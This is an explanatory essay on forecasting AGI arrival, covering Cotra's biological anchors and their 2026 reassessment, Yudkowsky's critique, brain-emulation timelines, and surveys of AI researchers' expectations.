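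Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, released two years later, does about 10¹⁵ at low precision, so a single chip now reaches that figure. Nobody has AGI on one chip, though, and Carlsmith warned that the software could be extremely hard to create.

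### Cotra's biological anchors

AI developers create most of that software by training it, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model is close to AGI but not the same.

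Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing can produce general intelligence. The computing that "trained" a brain can be defined in several ways, so Cotra used six guesses, called anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives these typical values and weights.

| Anchor | What training would take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
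| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network that learns from quick tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-sized computation with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same network, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same network, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
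| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's figure is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineered products are usually much less efficient than natural ones, and partly because the lower number would have implied that some AI systems of 2020 were already close to transformative.

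For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each did as much computing as a nematode. The resulting total of 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 600 million years works out to about 5,000 per second for each animal, or one per second for each chemical connection in the nematode *C. elegans*.

The neural network anchors assume that the model does as much computing as a brain in each "subjective second", the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. Cotra estimated how many parameters such a network would have and how much data it would need to learn them. The three versions differ in horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that answers questions about a sentence gets that feedback after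 one sentence, but a model that runs a company might wait months. The short-horizon figure of 10³² operations amounts to about three billion years of human experience, at 10¹⁵ operations per subjective second.

Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for this. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

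### How the forecast fared

Six years later, 2050 looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a later version of the model, expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. They expected the effective computing behind the best AI, which counts both extra computing and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on a single study of image recognition, and Cotra had said it was the least researched part of the model.

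By a rough calculation, the faster growth rate moves the date for reaching the medium-horizon anchor from 2041 to 2031. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Getting from there to the anchor takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. The calculation leaves out the slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025. A similar correction to Davidson's model moves its date from the early 2040s to about 2030.

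The brain estimate matters less because, at the actual rate of growth, a tenfold error in it moves the forecast date by only about a year. Even the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's main range amount to about four years. Astral Codex Ten also finds that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor for a human-sized brain that learns from tasks of hours to days.

### Yudkowsky's objection

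Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that evolution, brains and engineers use computing in different ways, so the amount one uses is almost no guide to how much another needs. Evolution tries out random changes and keeps what survives, while backpropagation calculates which way to change each weight. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the old estimates irrelevant, and he thought AGI would come before 2050.

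Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the framework as a way to put bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argues that developers will probably be able to afford some of the most extreme anchors this century if the trends continue. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away then has to explain why even that much computing wouldn't be enough. This is a good reply to people who expect AGI to take very long, but not to Yudkowsky, who expected it sooner than Cotra did. The upper bound is also open to doubt, because rerunning evolution would require a simulated world that favors intelligence, and knowing the number of operations needed doesn't explain how to build that world.

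Astral Codex Ten replies that the big change of method Yudkowsky predicted hasn't happened, because progress since 2020 has followed fairly smooth trends. But it credits him for expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did.

The models of 2026 partly test the anchors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. That is above the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5 percent weight, and about 1/1,400 of the short-horizon anchor.

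These models don't yet do everything people do, so the final requirement may be higher. But if AGI arrives after a few more years of similar progress, Cotra will have put most of the weight in her table on anchors that were far too high. Kaplan also thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than computing to recent gains. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is a poor guide to how much computing engineers need, though the gains came from steady improvement rather than one sudden discovery.

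Forecasters now have less need to compare AI with the brain. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but in its own model it estimates the computing required by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. This still requires a guess about what task length would be enough, but that guess is easier to correct than one about biology because each new AI model brings new results.

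### Dates for a human emulation

Forecasts that treat the brain as a design to copy have much later dates. In 2014 Anders Sandberg built a probabilistic model that combined uncertain estimates of when computing power, scanning and neuroscience would be sufficient. Assuming emulation is possible, the model gave a 50 percent chance of a human brain emulation before 2059 and a 10 percent chance before 2040. The middle half of the results ran from 2047 to 2074.

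In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The researchers also asked how likely it was that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough, in theory, to create a successful emulation without recordings of the brain's activity. The median answer was about 40 percent. A preserved brain also contains many molecules that an ordinary connectome leaves out, so the question allowed for more information than wiring alone.

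The same survey asked when emulation would be possible for different animals:

| Animal | Median date |
|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 2045 |
| Mouse | About 2065 |
| Human | About 2125 |

The estimates behind these medians differ widely, and neuroscientists have no special skill at predicting technology a century ahead. Schons is more optimistic and thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

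Past progress in recording brains also points to a long wait. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, counting both the number of neurons and how often researchers measure them, rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every two and a half years. As described earlier, sampling every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would need about 7,000 times the 2025 record rate, and doing the same for a human would need about 8.5 million times that record. If the trend continued, researchers would reach the mouse rate in about 2058 and the human rate in about 2084. The trend could easily stop sooner because light scatters in brain tissue. But researchers might never need such recordings if they find a rule that predicts function from structure and molecules. The date for a human emulation therefore depends heavily on whether that rule exists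 and how soon someone finds it.

Anyone who thinks AGI must copy a brain should expect it no earlier than the first emulation of a human brain. For everyone else, emulation dates matter only as a fallback. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an average of two prediction markets that gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Someone who accepted that forecast but saw a 5 percent chance that copying is necessary would lower it to 47.5 percent, while someone who saw a 40 percent chance would lower it to 30 percent. The evidence from AI systems supports a number much closer to 5 percent, so the dispute should add a long tail of late dates to a forecast without moving its median much.

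### Why brain-like AI would probably come first

A human emulation might still produce AGI first if other approaches stall. Byrnes and others doubt this even for a world in which language models lead nowhere, because partial knowledge of the brain would probably be enough to build AI:

1. To emulate a human brain, researchers have to learn how its neurons respond and how its synapses change.
2. They will learn this gradually, and some of it will explain how the brain learns.
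3. An AI developer can use those pieces and invent substitutes for the rest.
4. Someone emulating a person has much less freedom to use substitutes, and also needs that person's wiring and memories.
5. So brain-like AI will probably arrive before a human emulation.

Suppose neuroscientists discovered the cortex's learning rule but still couldn't explain a hundred kinds of cell in the brainstem. An AI developer could write some reward signals by hand and start training, but emulating a person's brain would have to wait until someone had explained the cells. Byrnes adds that the natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them. That wouldn't be a problem for an AI developer, but someone emulating a person would have to translate existing memories into the new format, perhaps with losses.

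Byrnes cites Koene in support. Koene has spent much of his career promoting emulation, but he too expects people to need a good understanding of the brain before they can emulate one. He wants to fund emulation partly because it could supply new ideas for AI, whereas Byrnes worries about what people would do with those ideas.

The second step is the weakest, because researchers might learn how each type of cell behaves without learning why the whole brain is intelligent, just as people simulated the MOS 6502 chip without a theory of how it runs a game. But a cell's behaviour includes the rule for how its synapses change, and that rule is also a large part of any learning algorithm. An emulation with fixed synapses wouldn't need the rule, but it couldn't learn a new job. So an emulation good enough to count as AGI would require knowledge that AI developers could use immediately.

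If AGI arrives first by another route, it could speed up brain emulation, but probably not enough to finish it in weeks. Powerful AI could trace neurons through images and design experiments, but much of the remaining work is physical. Technicians or robots would have to cut a human brain into more than a million cubic-millimetre blocks and treat each one with chemicals for several days. Imaging them all within a year would take thousands of microscopes. Neurons grown in a dish to test the rules of learning need one to three months to mature, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. Six months for all of this would be very optimistic.

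The first emulations would also be expensive. Emulating a human brain would take the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory estimated earlier, which would fill 16,000 to 33,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation running in real time would cost $32,000 to $65,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. Cheaper chips and simpler models would reduce this, but cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of AI that doesn't simulate neurons. Emulations would therefore be useful mainly when someone needed a particular person, rather than just someone to do the work.

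### Does emulation research speed up AI?

If what researchers learn from emulation also helps them build AI, funding emulation might make AGI arrive sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this could be dangerous. According to Eth, Bostrom considers AI loosely based on the brain the least safe of the main types, because it would be too messy for developers to reliably give it the values they choose, and it would lack the compassion that comes with copying a person. Work on emulation could therefore produce this type of AI before it produces an emulation, which would be safer. Bostrom also argues that AI designed from scratch will eventually be the most powerful kind, so reaching emulation first would mean two risky transitions instead of one.

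Eth replies that the second transition would be safer if careful, fast-thinking emulations managed it. He accepts that this works only if emulation advances relative to brain-inspired AI, and he suggests funding tools that help emulation more. He favors nanoscale probes that could observe synapses in a living brain, since emulation needs far more of that detail than brain-inspired AI does. But the same probes could help neuroscientists discover the learning rules, so emulation may not gain an advantage.

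Some critics conclude that emulation research does harm until it is almost finished. A half-finished project would produce models of learning that any AI company could use, but no human emulation to help manage the resulting AI. This stage is hard to skip because neuroscientists learn about different cells, regions and timescales at very different speeds. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make the problem worse, since it is easier to train a part to be useful than to train it to work as the human part did. The system might behave like a person for half a minute, then become less human as its artificial learning rules took over.

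Byrnes shares the worry about learning algorithms but supports mapping connectomes. He argues that a wiring diagram of the cortex is like a list of a trained network's weights, which reveals little about how the network was trained, so AI developers would gain little from it. The maps would be much more useful for understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits that researchers have mostly not had time to map. Those circuits may explain where human social instincts come from. If people ever build AI on the brain's learning algorithms, Byrnes wants them to know beforehand how to give it something like compassion. Maps of the human brain would also shorten the gap between brain-like AI and the first brain emulation.

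This argument is convincing for data on the wiring alone. It applies less well to the richer data that emulation needs, such as recordings of synapses changing as an animal learns, because those data are direct evidence about the learning rule. The stakes are probably small either way, because few people work on emulation and recent progress in AI has drawn little on neuroscience. Emulation research could speed up AGI noticeably only if mainstream methods stalled on exactly the problem that brains had solved.

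### What AI researchers expect

Surveys show how opinion on the routes has shifted, though their questions are rarely the same. In 2014 Vincent Müller and Bostrom published a survey with 170 replies from attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and some of the most cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050. Asked which approaches would contribute most, 48 percent chose cognitive science, 42 percent chose algorithms from computational neuroscience and 40 percent chose artificial neural networks. Overall, 29 percent chose whole brain emulation, but the share was 46 percent at a conference devoted to AGI and zero among the most cited researchers.

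Respondents gave those answers just as neural networks were beginning to dominate the field, and few foresaw how capable the networks would become. The most cited researchers have so far been right to doubt that emulation was the likely route, but only 29 of them replied, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

The AI Futures Project reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave median dates of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of AGI by a given year or the year by which AGI would reach a given probability. Because these are two ways of asking the same question, the difference suggests that the respondents had no firm view of the date.

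In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 percent called this unlikely or very unlikely. Supporters of brain-like AI sometimes cite this result, but someone who doubts scaling might expect AGI to require logic-based systems, robotics or a learning method with no counterpart in biology. The respondents also answered before AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics, so some might answer differently now, and "current approaches" now refers to different methods than it did then.
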